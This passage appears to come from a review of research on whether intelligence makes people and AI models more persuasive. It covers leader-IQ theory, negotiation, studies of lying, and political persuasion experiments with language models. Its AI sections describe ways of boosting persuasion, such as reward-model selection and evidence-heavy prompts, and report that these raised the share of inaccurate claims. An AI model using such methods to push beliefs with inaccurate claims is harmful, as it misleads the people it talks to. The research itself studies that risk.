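| 107.5 | 69% | 38% | 31% | 7% |
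| 118 | 88% | 31% | 12% | 19% |
| 130 | 98% | 14% | 2% | 11% |
| 145 | 99.9% | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |

A leader with an IQ of 130 has less influence than one at 118 but more than one at 107.5. Even a leader at 145 has more influence than someone of exactly average ability, who has too many critics.

The best gap in intelligence between a leader and a group depends on what the group wants. If its members care mainly about getting along, critics matter less. If critics don't count, the best gap is only half a standard deviation. Simonton gives a range of 8 to 20 points in *Abstracts 1-199*, depending on the version of the theory.

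A leader's ideal IQ also depends on the group's average. It is about 118 for a group averaging 100 and about 133 for a group averaging 115. A physicist who confuses a sales team might still lead a laboratory well.

These figures assume that ability varies as much within each group as in the whole population. That is unlikely, because schools and employers sort people by ability. If a group's scores have a standard deviation of s points, and people can follow someone up to c points above them, the same calculation gives a best gap of

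c/2 + (s²/c) × ln 2.

When s and c are both 15, the gap is 18 points, so the best leader for a group averaging 115 would have an IQ of about 133. In a more uniform group with the same average, where s = 10, the gap is 12 points and the best leader would have an IQ of about 127.

The formula also shows that the best gap depends only weakly on how well people understand someone cleverer than they are. If they could follow a leader 30 points above them instead of 15, the best gap would rise only from 18 points to 20. A study could therefore find a peak at the predicted gap even if Simonton's comprehension limit were badly wrong.

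### A test on middle managers

Over six years, John Antonakis of the University of Lausanne and Robert House of the University of Pennsylvania collected data on 379 middle managers, most of whom worked for multinational companies in Europe. Each company's human resources office chose about a dozen raters per manager, so that managers couldn't pick people who liked them. Most raters were subordinates, and the rest were peers or the manager's boss. The 2,905 raters anonymously scored the managers on 13 styles of leadership. Ten of the styles, such as inspiring people, setting a strategy and helping subordinates reach their goals, are typical of effective leaders. Raters often disagreed, and differences between managers accounted for only about 16% of the variation in individual ratings.

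The researchers measured intelligence with the Wonderlic Personnel Test, which takes 12 minutes. They did not always have time to give it, so they had scores for only 171 managers, whose average IQ was about 111. The managers took the test in English, probably a second language for most of them, so their scores may partly reflect how well they knew the language.

Antonakis and colleagues fitted an equation of the form

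rating = a + b₁ × IQ + b₂ × IQ² + other characteristics.

If b₁ is positive and b₂ is negative, the equation describes a parabola that rises and then falls. The other characteristics were the manager's age, sex and personality, and the company, country and year. The researchers also corrected for measurement error.

The squared IQ term was negative and statistically significant for seven of the ten effective styles, and borderline for an eighth. Across these eight styles, ratings peaked at an average IQ of 120. Averaged over all 13 styles, a straight-line effect of IQ explained an extra 0.5% of the variation in ratings, and the squared term explained another 3.4%.

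The next table shows the average slope of the curve at four levels of IQ. A slope of 0.55 means that ratings at that IQ level were rising by 0.55 standard deviations for each standard deviation of IQ (about 12 points among these managers).

| Manager's IQ | Slope | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 106 | +0.55 | Yes |
| 111 | +0.33 | Yes |
| 124 | −0.37 | Borderline (p < 0.10) |
| 128 | −0.61 | Yes |

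The decline is therefore reliable only from an IQ of about 128 up, and even there it was significant at the usual 5% level for only three of the eight styles taken separately. The published figures also don't quite agree. A parabola's slope changes at a constant rate, so the peak can be calculated from the slopes in the table, which put it nearer 117 than 120. The true decline may be gentler than those slopes suggest.

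Antonakis and colleagues had also expected overly intelligent managers to score higher on ineffective styles, such as avoiding decisions, but did not find this. Fradera (2017), in *Very intelligent people make less effective leaders*, points out that the data don't show why the cleverest managers got lower ratings for the effective styles. Their language may have been too complex, or they may have struggled to anticipate what others would find difficult.

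### Is the decline real?

The result held when the researchers removed a possible outlier and when they gave more weight to managers with more raters. Raters' overall satisfaction with a manager followed a similar curve.

But 171 people is a small sample for detecting a curve, especially with nearly 40 predictors in the equation, so the study probably overestimates the curve's size. The results for the eight styles are also not independent evidence, because the same raters scored all of them and managers who did well on one tended to do well on the others. Few managers were in the range that matters most. If scores were normally distributed, about 38 of the 171 were above the peak and only about ten were above IQ 128.

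A parabola is also a poor tool for telling a decline from a plateau. If seven managers with IQs of 90, 100 and so on up to 150 had ratings of 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 3, no rating would fall as IQ rose, yet the best-fitting parabola would peak at about IQ 138 and then go down. Uri Simonsohn's *Two Lines* (2018) criticises inverted-U findings on these grounds and recommends fitting one straight line to the lower part of the range and another to the upper part, and accepting a decline only if the second line slopes significantly downwards. Antonakis and colleagues used a parabola throughout. Their data are good evidence that the benefit of intelligence levels off among managers, but much weaker evidence that it reverses.

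The way people are promoted could also produce a decline. Someone of ordinary intelligence probably needs good people skills to become a manager, whereas a brilliant engineer may get the job without them. Brilliant people with good people skills may not stay in middle management for long. Antonakis and colleagues cite research showing that people in the top 1% of intelligence are heavily overrepresented among the chief executives of America's largest companies. The most intelligent middle managers could then be unusually bad with people even if intelligence never harmed anyone's leadership. Adjusting for personality would remove only part of this problem.

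*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* avoids the effects of selection by employers because it uses ability measured in youth. It followed 48,558 people in four American and British studies and looked at their later work, education, health and social lives. Higher ability was generally an advantage, with no sign of a point beyond which it stopped helping or did harm. Allowing for a curved relationship instead of a straight line explained an average of only 0.1% more of the variation in outcomes. This makes a general penalty for high intelligence very unlikely. It doesn't rule out Simonton's curve, though, because a person can have a successful career without being good at winning over less able colleagues.

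### Was it the gap that mattered?

Simonton's theory concerns the gap in intelligence between leaders and their groups, but Antonakis and colleagues did not test the followers' intelligence. They assumed an average IQ of about 106, based on the test publisher's figures for office workers, and added 18 to predict that ratings would peak for leaders with an IQ of 124. Since they used the same average for every group, their results can show that ratings depend on the leader's intelligence but not whether the gap matters. The data would look the same if the best IQ for a leader were 120 in every group.

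The observed peak of 120 was within the prediction's margin of error. The researchers suggest that they may have overestimated the followers' average by four points, or that these managers' jobs depended more on relationships than on tasks, which would lower the optimum. Either is possible, but unless someone measures the group's ability and priorities first, the theory is hard to refute because it can explain a peak at 115 as easily as one at 124.

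The prediction was also not fully independent of the data. Simonton published the theory decades earlier, so he can't have fitted it to these managers. But Antonakis told EHS Today (*Are You Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, 2017) that he noticed the match only when the data came in, and then invited Simonton to be a co-author. The researchers could therefore have known where the curve peaked when they chose an average for the followers.

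A smaller study by the psychologist Robert Sternberg and a graduate student did consider every group member's intelligence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence, Social Skills*, 96 volunteers worked on problems alone and in groups of three. The IQ of the most intelligent member predicted how well a group did, and mattered more than the group's average IQ. But it did not predict performance when that member was far more intelligent than the other two. Sternberg suggested that the others might not recognise or accept the best ideas, or might feel threatened.

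This is more direct evidence that the gap matters, because a group can benefit from its most intelligent member only if the others listen. But 96 people make at most 32 groups of three, and few of those can have had an extreme gap. The study also measured how well groups performed, not whether anyone changed their mind, so the most intelligent member might have failed to persuade the others or stopped trying.

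### Ratings, votes and beliefs

A manager rated low for leadership may still have persuaded people. Subordinates might accept a clever manager's arguments but find the manager cold. *Do Chameleons Lead Better?* notes that ratings also reflect people's preconceptions about effective leaders, including that they are intelligent.

Of the eight styles that followed a curve in the 2017 study, inspiring people is probably the closest to persuasion, but it also had the weakest evidence of a curve. Its squared term was only borderline significant, and the decline at IQ 128 was not significant. The evidence was strongest for the admirable qualities that raters saw in the manager. Very intelligent managers may therefore be less admired without being much less persuasive.

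Elections come closer to measuring persuasion, since a candidate has to win votes. Simonton's estimates of American presidents' intelligence correlate at 0.55 with historians' ratings of their performance, yet the most brilliant presidents entered office with the narrowest victories. The psychologist Cecil Gibb remarked that the crowd "prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". However, the analysis of performance covered only 41 presidents, none of whom took an IQ test. The size of a victory also depends on the opponent and the economy.

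The comprehension penalty also depends on the assumption in Simonton's model that leaders speak at their own level, which a skilled persuader might avoid doing. Antonakis and colleagues acknowledge that if leaders could simplify their message without losing anyone's respect, comprehension would no longer limit their influence, which would keep rising with intelligence. They argue that leaders don't do this because simplifying can seem condescending to less able people and unsophisticated to everyone else. The University of Lausanne's *The leadership IQ dilemma* adds that clever leaders are unlikely to find it practical to appear less intelligent.

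This seems too pessimistic. A good teacher can explain fractions to a ten-year-old without seeming condescending or dim. Simplifying is harder in front of a mixed audience, where the version that suits one person may bore another. A persuader talking to one person at a time doesn't have that problem, and perhaps an AI system wouldn't either. Intelligence may even help with finding a simpler explanation, though the skill probably depends more on noticing when people are confused. *Do Chameleons Lead Better?* argues that people who closely monitor how they come across are better at picking up followers' needs and adapting to them.

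Simonton's model also leaves out people who trust an expert without following the reasoning. It fits manipulators even less well because it assumes that leaders show their true ability. A fraudster can hide theirs, and may do better if the target doesn't follow the details. If very intelligent leaders lose influence mainly because their language is complicated, the effect should disappear when they give the same arguments in plain words. Plain words may not be enough if the cause is that they seem remote or threatening. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by testing the intelligence of both leaders and followers, varying only the wording, and measuring followers' beliefs before and after.

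## Writers, negotiators and liars: does general ability help?

Ratings of a leader reflect both how persuasive the leader is and how much people like them. Researchers have also studied narrower tasks, such as writing a political argument, bargaining over a contract or trying to tell a convincing lie. Success on these tasks measures persuasion more directly, and studies of bargaining and lying have included tests of general ability.

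### Political arguments by ordinary people

For *Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments*, Lees, Todd and Barranti (2023) paid 594 Democrats and Republicans to write an argument on a political topic of their choice. They asked some to persuade a typical member of their own party, some a typical member of the other party, and the rest an average American. They doubled the pay of writers whose arguments ranked in the top quarter of their group.

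A sample of 3,131 people, matched to the American population, then read six arguments each. They rated each argument's strength, its validity and their satisfaction with it. The study's 54,686 ratings therefore come from about 18,200 readings, or roughly 30 per argument. Readers knew nothing about the writer except their party.

The next table shows how many standard deviations each factor shifted the ratings, with the other factors held constant. For traits and length, the figure is the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase.

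| Factor | Effect on rated persuasiveness |
|---|---|
| Addressed to the writer's own party (compared with the average American) | +0.21 |
| Addressed to the other party (compared with the average American) | −0.38 |
| Writer is a woman | +0.09 |
| Longer argument | +0.09 |
| Writer more intellectually humble | +0.06 |
| Writer more conservative | −0.07 |
| Writer identifies more strongly with a party | −0.06 |

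Intellectual humility is how much people recognise that their beliefs might be wrong. Humble writers may have been more open about their uncertainty, which can make an argument more persuasive. But the audience mattered several times more than any trait of the writer.

Nobody in the study took an intelligence test. Lees and colleagues adjusted for the writers' education but didn't report its estimated effect in their main results. The closest evidence on ability is that arguments written at a higher reading level tended to get better ratings. This doesn't fit well with Simonton's idea that able people lose influence because others can't follow them, though few of these writers were probably hard to follow. Reading level also reflects schooling and effort, so it is a poor substitute for an IQ score.

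No trait of the writer could have explained much of the variation, because readers disagreed so much about the same argument. The average ratings were fairly reliable, at 0.83, where 1 is perfect. But if that figure describes the average of about 30 readers, the correlation between any two readers' ratings was only about 0.14.

The ratings also may not track persuasion closely. Someone can call an argument strong without changing their opinion, or call it valid because they already agreed with it. Readers could see the writer's party, so prejudice against conservatives might explain some of the liberals' advantage.

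### Creating value and claiming it

Negotiation has a more objective outcome, because researchers can count what each side gets. Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein's (2013) meta-analysis, *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, found that cognitive ability predicted several measures of success, as did emotional intelligence and many personality traits. The effects were stronger in real workplaces than in laboratories. These findings challenged researchers' decades-old belief that personal characteristics made little difference to negotiation outcomes.

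"Success" in a negotiation, however, can mean outwitting the other side or finding a trade that benefits both. Suppose a recruiter and a new employee are negotiating over holidays and the starting date. The full holiday allowance is worth 800 points to the employee, and refusing it is worth 200 to the recruiter. An early start is worth 800 points to the recruiter, and a late one is worth 200 to the employee. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 500 points. If the employee gets the holidays and the recruiter gets the early start, each gets 800. The trade raises their combined total by 600 points without either side outwitting the other.

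Now suppose they also have to divide 1,000 points of salary, so each point one side claims comes out of the other's share. Claiming value is closer to what people fear from a clever manipulator, since it means getting someone to accept less than they could have had.

General ability seems to help negotiators mainly with creating value. Among 184 pairs of American management students haggling over the price of an industrial commodity, scores on the business-school admission test barely correlated with how good a price each person got (0.09 for buyers and 0.02 for sellers). If the more able person in each pair had usually got the better deal, both correlations should have been clearly positive.

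The result was different when other pairs of students at a similar level negotiated a clause in a shopping centre's lease, where they had to invent their own solutions. Among the 38 pairs who reached a deal and had test scores, those with higher combined scores tended to reach agreements that served both sides better (a correlation of 0.50). But ability did not help the person who had it. More able developers got better deals for the shop they were negotiating with (also a correlation of 0.50) and, if anything, slightly worse ones for themselves. With so few pairs, the true value of either correlation could easily be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7.

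Schlegel, Mehu and colleagues (2017), in *Sense and sensibility*, count four earlier studies of general ability in negotiation. All four found that more able pairs created more value between them, though the effects were small.

Schlegel and colleagues did not find even that in their own experiment. They had 65 pairs of French-speaking adults, mostly students, play a recruiter and an employee who had to agree on eight issues in half an hour. Two issues were pure conflicts like the salary above, two were ones where both sides secretly wanted the same thing, and four allowed trades. Participants earned money for their points. Scores on a 20-minute reasoning test predicted neither the pair's total nor either person's share.

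Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect a modest effect reliably. Their task also gave negotiators five fixed options per issue, which left less room for invention than the lease did. Their test covered basic reasoning, while the business-school test used in the earlier studies also draws on skills such as interpreting graphs and writing analytically.

Two reviews titled *Individual Differences in Negotiation* reach compatible conclusions. The earlier one concludes that intelligence and creativity help people reach win-win agreements, but that positive expectations and feeling comfortable with negotiating predict performance most strongly and reliably. In the later one, Elfenbein (2021) still describes the results for personal characteristics as relatively weak, and argues that researchers need to study both negotiators' traits together.

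Some people seem to be consistently better negotiators than others. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?* describes a study in which nearly 150 business students each negotiated with every other member of a small group, using a different scenario each time. Consistent differences between individuals accounted for 46% of the variation in their scores. Intelligence is probably a minor part of the skill or skills involved. Sharma (2015), in *The Role of Affect, Personality, and Intelligence in Negotiation*, found that assertiveness and compassion predicted how well people negotiated, even after accounting for their intelligence.

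### Are intelligent people better liars?

Intelligence seems more likely to help with lying, because a liar has to hold back the truth, invent something plausible, mix it with true details and remember what they have said. But a large meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly tell lies from truths only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so even a mediocre liar will often get away with it.

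Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues (2023), in *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?*, tested 400 Polish adults. For each person, the researchers picked two controversial topics on which that person had a clear opinion. On one topic, the person made two spoken statements with no time to prepare, one for their real view and one for the opposite view, each lasting at least two minutes. On the other topic, they wrote both statements, with at least five minutes for each. Participants knew that other people would try to guess what they really thought.

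Three people then read each statement, or a transcript if it was spoken, and decided whether the person meant it. Each lie could therefore fool between zero and three readers.

Participants also took several mental tests:

- Fluid intelligence: choosing the missing piece of increasingly difficult visual patterns.
- Verbal fluency: naming as many animals as possible in a minute, then as many words beginning with "p".
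- Working memory and self-control: pressing a button only when a shape matched the one shown three steps earlier.
- Task switching: alternating between judging numbers and judging letters, with a score for how much the switching slowed them down.

Only fluid intelligence predicted who lied convincingly, and only in speech. It accounted for about 3% of the variation in how many readers a spoken lie fooled. That is a correlation of about 0.17, the same as the raw correlation between intelligence and leadership. The p-value was 0.003, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke of testing four abilities on two kinds of lie. Verbal fluency did not improve the prediction, which is surprising if eloquence makes people good liars.

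Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues think that intelligence matters when people have to make something up on the spot, and that time to plan and edit lets less intelligent people do as well. Readers did find written lies more believable than spoken ones. But the researchers analysed speech and writing separately and didn't test whether the link with intelligence was stronger in speech. Finding a significant link in speech but not in writing is only weak evidence that the two differ.

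It is also unclear whether intelligence helped with lying in particular. The statements that readers believed were longer, more abstract and more complex than those they doubted. Intelligent people may talk like that even when they are being honest, which would make them more believable in general. This makes little difference to someone listening to a clever liar, but it means the experiment doesn't settle whether deception draws on intelligence more than honest argument does.

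The study probably understates the link, for two reasons. Three yes-or-no guesses are a crude measure of how believable a statement is. The researchers also excluded about a fifth of the participants, including some who misunderstood the instructions, said too little or did the mental tests carelessly. These people may well have been among the weaker scorers and the worse liars.

Other studies of ability and lying have mixed results. Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues cite an experiment by Moritz Michels and colleagues in which 55 people told two true stories about their lives and one false one. Intelligence had no relation to how many people failed to spot the false story. But an experiment with 55 people has only about a one in four chance of detecting a correlation of 0.17. In another experiment, more intelligent people were better at faking a personality questionnaire to suit an employer.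 That is a kind of deception, but it involves no listener who might become suspicious. A meta-analysis of 47 papers on children found a correlation of only 0.13 between lying and executive functions, the mental skills involved in self-control and switching between tasks.

Cold, manipulative people do not seem to be unusually clever, despite their popular image. In 2013, Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues pooled 48 samples and found no consistent relation between general mental ability and the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a cynical willingness to use other people). People with these traits lie more often and think they are good at it, but Michels and colleagues found that they were no better at lying undetected.

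### Reading people and thinking fast

Even if general ability has little direct effect, it might help people acquire skills that persuaders need, such as noticing how someone is reacting. Murphy and Hall (2010), in *Intelligence and interpersonal sensitivity*, pooled 38 samples totalling 2,988 people. Participants looked at photographs or videos of strangers, or listened to their voices, and judged what the strangers felt, meant or were like. Their accuracy correlated at 0.19 with intelligence, with a margin of error of about 0.04.

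The correlation was slightly higher for recognising emotions (0.22) than for working out what someone meant by their behaviour (0.17). It averaged 0.10 in the twelve samples tested with the same set of clips of one woman, and 0.21 in the rest. Only one sample, of 100 people, was tested on detecting deception. Its correlation of 0.14 could easily be due to chance, so this research offers little evidence that intelligent targets are better at reading a liar's face or voice.

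Schlegel and colleagues also tested whether reading people well helps a negotiator, measuring the skill with 83 short clips of actors expressing 14 emotions. When the recruiter was good at recognising emotions, the pair created more value, but the extra points tended to go to the employee. Negotiators also found counterparts with this skill more likeable and cooperative. By contrast, *Reading your Counterpart*, a study in Singapore, found that sellers who were better at recognising facial expressions both created more value and claimed more of it for themselves. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that the Singapore participants, who were negotiating as part of a management course, may have cared more about winning. If so, people can use the skill for whatever goal they have, including manipulation.

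Either way, intelligence can't improve persuasion much just by helping people read others. Suppose, generously, that reading people well had a correlation of 0.3 with persuading them. Intelligence has a correlation of 0.19 with reading people well, so if it helped only through this skill, its correlation with persuasion would be about 0.06 (0.19 × 0.3). A study would need about 2,400 persuaders to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small.

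Speed may matter more than depth in conversation. The Association for Psychological Science's *Quick Thinkers Are Charismatic* reports two studies by William von Hippel and colleagues, with a total of 417 participants. Participants answered 30 easy questions, such as naming a precious gem, as fast as they could. In the second study, they also had to locate dots and identify patterns quickly. Their friends rated how charismatic, funny and quick-witted they were. Faster people got higher ratings, even after the researchers adjusted for intelligence and personality, and speed mattered more than IQ. Von Hippel had expected the opposite. He suggests that considering many responses quickly is more useful socially than knowing the right answer to a hard question.

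The result partly follows from the measure, since friends would naturally think quick people were quick-witted. Speed did not predict other social skills, including handling conflict and interpreting others' feelings. Charisma is also not the same as persuasiveness, because people can enjoy someone's company without taking their advice. Still, the finding fits the Polish study, where ability helped only those who had to speak without preparation, and persuaders who can draft and revise have less need to think quickly.

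### Professionals who choose messages for a living

Experience might help even though general ability does not. Political consultants and campaign staff spend their careers deciding what to say to voters, so one would expect them to have learned what works.

In 2024, political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla and their colleagues reported a test of this with 172 campaign messages on 21 issues. They measured how much each message persuaded people in large randomised experiments, then asked more than 1,500 political practitioners to predict the results. The practitioners did barely better than chance, and hardly better than members of the public once the researchers adjusted for the public's overestimate of how much messages persuade people. Practitioners with long experience or expertise in the issue did no better than the rest.

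One reason may be that the messages didn't differ much in their effects, so there was little to predict. Another is that campaigns rarely find out which of their messages changed anyone's mind, so a consultant who picks a weak slogan but wins the election may go on believing the slogan worked.

The study tested how well people pick messages, not how well they write them or argue face to face. Someone who can't predict which leaflet will work may still be good at noticing a voter's doubts and answering them. The study also didn't test whether the most intelligent practitioners made better predictions. But it does weaken the common idea that a brilliant persuader simply knows what to say. When feedback is this poor, a clever person may have little to learn from. Testing many messages and keeping the best ones is more promising, and it depends more on data and large samples than on insight.

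### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have given persuaders an IQ test and then measured how far their targets' beliefs moved compared with a control group. Lees and colleagues studied persuasive writing but didn't test intelligence or measure belief change. The negotiation studies tested ability, but a negotiator can accept a worse deal without believing anything new. In the Polish study, readers judged whether someone was sincere, but nobody asked them whether their own views on the topic had changed.

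The experiment would be simple in principle. Researchers would test the intelligence of a broad sample of adults, randomly assign each one several targets to persuade and positions to argue, and record the targets' opinions before and after. To separate intelligence from knowledge and effort, they would have to measure those too, or give every persuader the same briefing.

Testing whether more intelligent people are more persuasive could require a very large study. Suppose persuaders' skill varies with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, the small spread measured within groups of human persuaders in 2026, and has a correlation of 0.2 with intelligence. A persuader one standard deviation more intelligent than average would then move people by an extra 0.14 points (0.7 × 0.2). If targets' final ratings vary with a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for their first ratings,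 a study would need about 90,000 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

A sample with a wider range of ability might show larger differences in skill, which would take fewer conversations to detect. If persuaders' skill varied by 2 points instead of 0.7, about 11,000 would be enough.

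## Larger AI models as persuaders and as targets

Researchers can vary an AI persuader's ability while holding much else constant, which they can't do with people. AI also makes large numbers of conversations affordable. One set of experiments in 2025 produced more than 91,000 conversations, about as many as a study of human persuaders' intelligence might need.

### From written messages to conversations

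In 2024, the AI company Anthropic found that each generation of its Claude models wrote more persuasive arguments than the one before. The most persuasive, Claude 3 Opus, did about as well as human writers. But the generations differed in size, training data and post-training, so the comparison couldn't show what made the newer models more persuasive.

In the same year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had models of very different sizes write single messages about political issues. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reports that the largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Much of the benefit of size seemed to come from staying coherent and on topic, which even fairly small models can do.

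An able persuader may have little chance to show its ability in a single message, because it can't respond to objections. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested conversations instead, with 76,977 adults in the UK. They gave each person one of 707 political positions, balanced between left and right, on subjects such as housing and immigration. People talked to one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes on average, while the control group had no persuasive conversation.

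GPT-4o shifted people's views by 6.1 percentage points with a 200-word message, and by 2.9 points more in conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

### Ten times the computation

The smallest model had half a billion parameters, and the largest had used tens of thousands of times as much training computation. The researchers held post-training constant across the open models, whose parameters anyone can download, by training each on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. The commercial models came with whatever post-training their developers had given them.

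Across all the models, each tenfold increase in training computation added 1.59 pp of persuasion (plausible range 1.07 to 2.13). It added 1.83 pp among the open models with identical post-training, which come closest to isolating the effect of scale. The largest of these models used about 5,000 times as much training computation as the smallest, so the trend implies a difference of almost 7 pp between them. That is far larger than the differences within any group of human persuaders in the 2026 experiments. However, a model with half a billion parameters struggles to hold a sensible conversation, so part of this gain may again come from reaching basic competence.

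Among models with commercial-style post-training, the estimated effect was only 0.32 percentage points per tenfold increase in scale, and it was not clearly different from zero. The third experiment shows why the effect of scale is hard to detect in these models.

| Model | Estimated training computation (GPT-4o = 1) | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 release | 1 | 8.6 pp |
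| GPT-4o, March 2025 release | 1 | 11.8 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 pp |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 9.1 pp |

Grok-3 used about twelve times as much computation as the newer GPT-4o and persuaded people less.

### A hundredfold increase

The fitted trend is

persuasive effect = a + 1.59 × log₁₀(training computation),

where a is a constant. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so it adds 2 × 1.59 = 3.18 pp (Hackenburg and colleagues give 3.19, from unrounded figures). They put the effect of the leading models of early 2025 at 10.6 pp, which would rise to about 13.8 pp. Doubling the effect to 21.2 pp would take 10.6 / 1.59 = 6.7 tenfold increases, or nearly five million times as much computation.

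These forecasts are not very reliable. The estimate of 1.59 depends heavily on small open models. The slope for commercial models implies that a hundredfold increase would add 0.6 pp, with a plausible range from a loss of 2.4 pp to a gain of 3.7 pp. The researchers chose a straight line because a flexible curve did not predict the results significantly better, but the trend may not stay straight beyond the largest model they tested. Opinions can also move only so far on a 100-point scale. Outside a paid survey, many people wouldn't sit through a long political discussion with a chatbot.

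The forecast could also be too low, because developers improve models in ways other than scale. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* covers models available by May 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models from late 2025 persuaded people better than real campaign adverts did, whereas earlier research had found older models about as persuasive as such adverts. Both scale and better post-training may have contributed to this improvement.

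### Cheaper ways to gain persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. In the simpler one, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other used a reward model, a second AI system trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies change people's minds. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked one to send.

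They also varied the instructions. One prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, and others added a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or giving facts and evidence. To test personalisation, they gave some models the person's initial rating and reasons, and in later experiments they added details such as age, education and political party.

| Change | Gain in persuasion | Effect without the change |
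|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation (predicted) | 1.59 pp | 10.6 pp |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 pp | 7.3 pp |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 pp | 9.8 pp |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | 0.26 pp (could be zero) | 7.3 pp |
| Prompt to give facts and evidence | 2.29 pp | 8.3 pp |
| Personalisation | 0.43 pp | 8.5 pp |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, which can run on a good laptop, from about 6 pp to 9 pp. This matched the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, which had used about 50 times as much training computation. On the fitted trend, a fiftyfold increase in computation corresponds to a gain of 2.7 pp, roughly the same as the gain from the reward model. The reward model helped commercial models less, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that choosing among them made little difference.

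No method of personalisation added more than 1 percentage point. This is surprising if one expects an intelligent persuader to succeed by finding the target's weak spot. Appealing to people's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing both did worse than the basic prompt.

Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to give facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. Its claims were also about 13 percentage points less likely to be accurate than those of the older, less persuasive release. Larger open models were more accurate than smaller ones, but the largest models overall were not always more accurate. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the tiny Llama.

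The false claims were probably a side effect of the persuasion, not its cause. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its accuracy fell slightly and it became, if anything, less persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims.

Combining the best model, prompt and post-training gave an effect of 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 points for the average condition. On the fitted trend, adding those 6.5 points would take about 12,000 times as much computation. Among people who initially disagreed, the effect was 26.5 points. Nearly 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate.

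### Scale is only a rough measure of intelligence

A model trained with more computation usually reasons better, but it also knows more facts, and comparing the open models in these experiments can't separate the two effects. Hackenburg and colleagues link persuasion closely to claim density, so the larger models may have been more persuasive because they had more facts to offer rather than because they reasoned better.

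Scale also doesn't account for much of what makes recent models capable. Developers now use post-training to improve reasoning, so two models of equal scale can differ greatly in ability. Even the scale of commercial models is uncertain, and the figure for GPT-4.5 rests partly on remarks by industry insiders.

Benchmark scores don't obviously predict persuasiveness any better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* ranks Claude Sonnet 4 as the most persuasive of four models, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. Yet Grok 4 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on many reasoning tests when it came out. The comparison covers only four models, each post-trained differently, so it is a reason not to assume a link rather than evidence that none exists. A better test would give models the same post-training and then compare their reasoning scores, knowledge and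 persuasiveness.

### An average of people and machines

If general ability made AI more persuasive, one might expect AI to have overtaken people gradually. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the experiments that had compared the two directly. Only seven studies, with 12 estimates and 17,422 participants, met its criteria. AI and people were about equally persuasive on average, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour (range −0.05 to 0.09).

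The estimates behind the average varied widely, and about 76% of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. In some studies people read a health message, while in others they debated politics or took a quiz with an adviser. Some studies measured changes in opinion or behaviour, and one only asked people how effective they found a message.

Hölbling and colleagues found that neither the model, the topic nor the format (a message or a conversation) significantly explained the differences on its own. Together, the three seemed to explain 82% of the variation, with conversations favouring AI. But this combined analysis estimated six numbers from 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may fit noise. Its estimates also implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe.

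The meta-analysis's search ended in May 2025. The newest model it covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and five of the 12 estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The earliest studies found a slight advantage for people, and later ones brought the average difference up to zero, but the later studies also used more conversations. The meta-analysis is therefore decent evidence that early models matched people in many settings, but weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

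### When the target is a model too

Experiments on people can vary the AI persuader but not the target's ability. If the target is also a model, researchers can vary both and run as many trials as they can pay for.

In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, a master's thesis at Eindhoven University of Technology, Roy (2025) tested nine open models, including four from the Qwen1.5 family with 1.8, 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each model played 18 invented characters, such as a Ghanaian fisherman or a Russian AI researcher in Germany, and argued in character for or against statements from tweets about the war in Ukraine. Another model, also playing a character, then read the argument.

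To measure the target's belief, Roy asked it five questions about each statement, before and after it had read the argument. He used the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer, and compared the two sets of scores with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This takes the midpoint M between the earlier distribution P and the later one Q, and averages how far each lies from it:

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

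where KL is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The result is zero if nothing changes. In a simplified case with one true-or-false question, a target whose belief in a statement rises from 50% to 80% scores 0.05. A target whose belief falls from 50% to 20% also scores 0.05. The measure therefore can't distinguish a target that accepted an argument from one that reacted against it.

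Within the Qwen family, the persuader's size hardly mattered. Against the smallest target, the 14-billion-parameter persuader did slightly worse than the 1.8-billion one. The target's size mattered much more. The 7-billion model was persuaded most, and the 14-billion model was barely persuaded, whichever model was arguing. Across all nine models, average scores also varied more between targets (about 0.04 to 0.25) than between persuaders (about 0.12 to 0.15).

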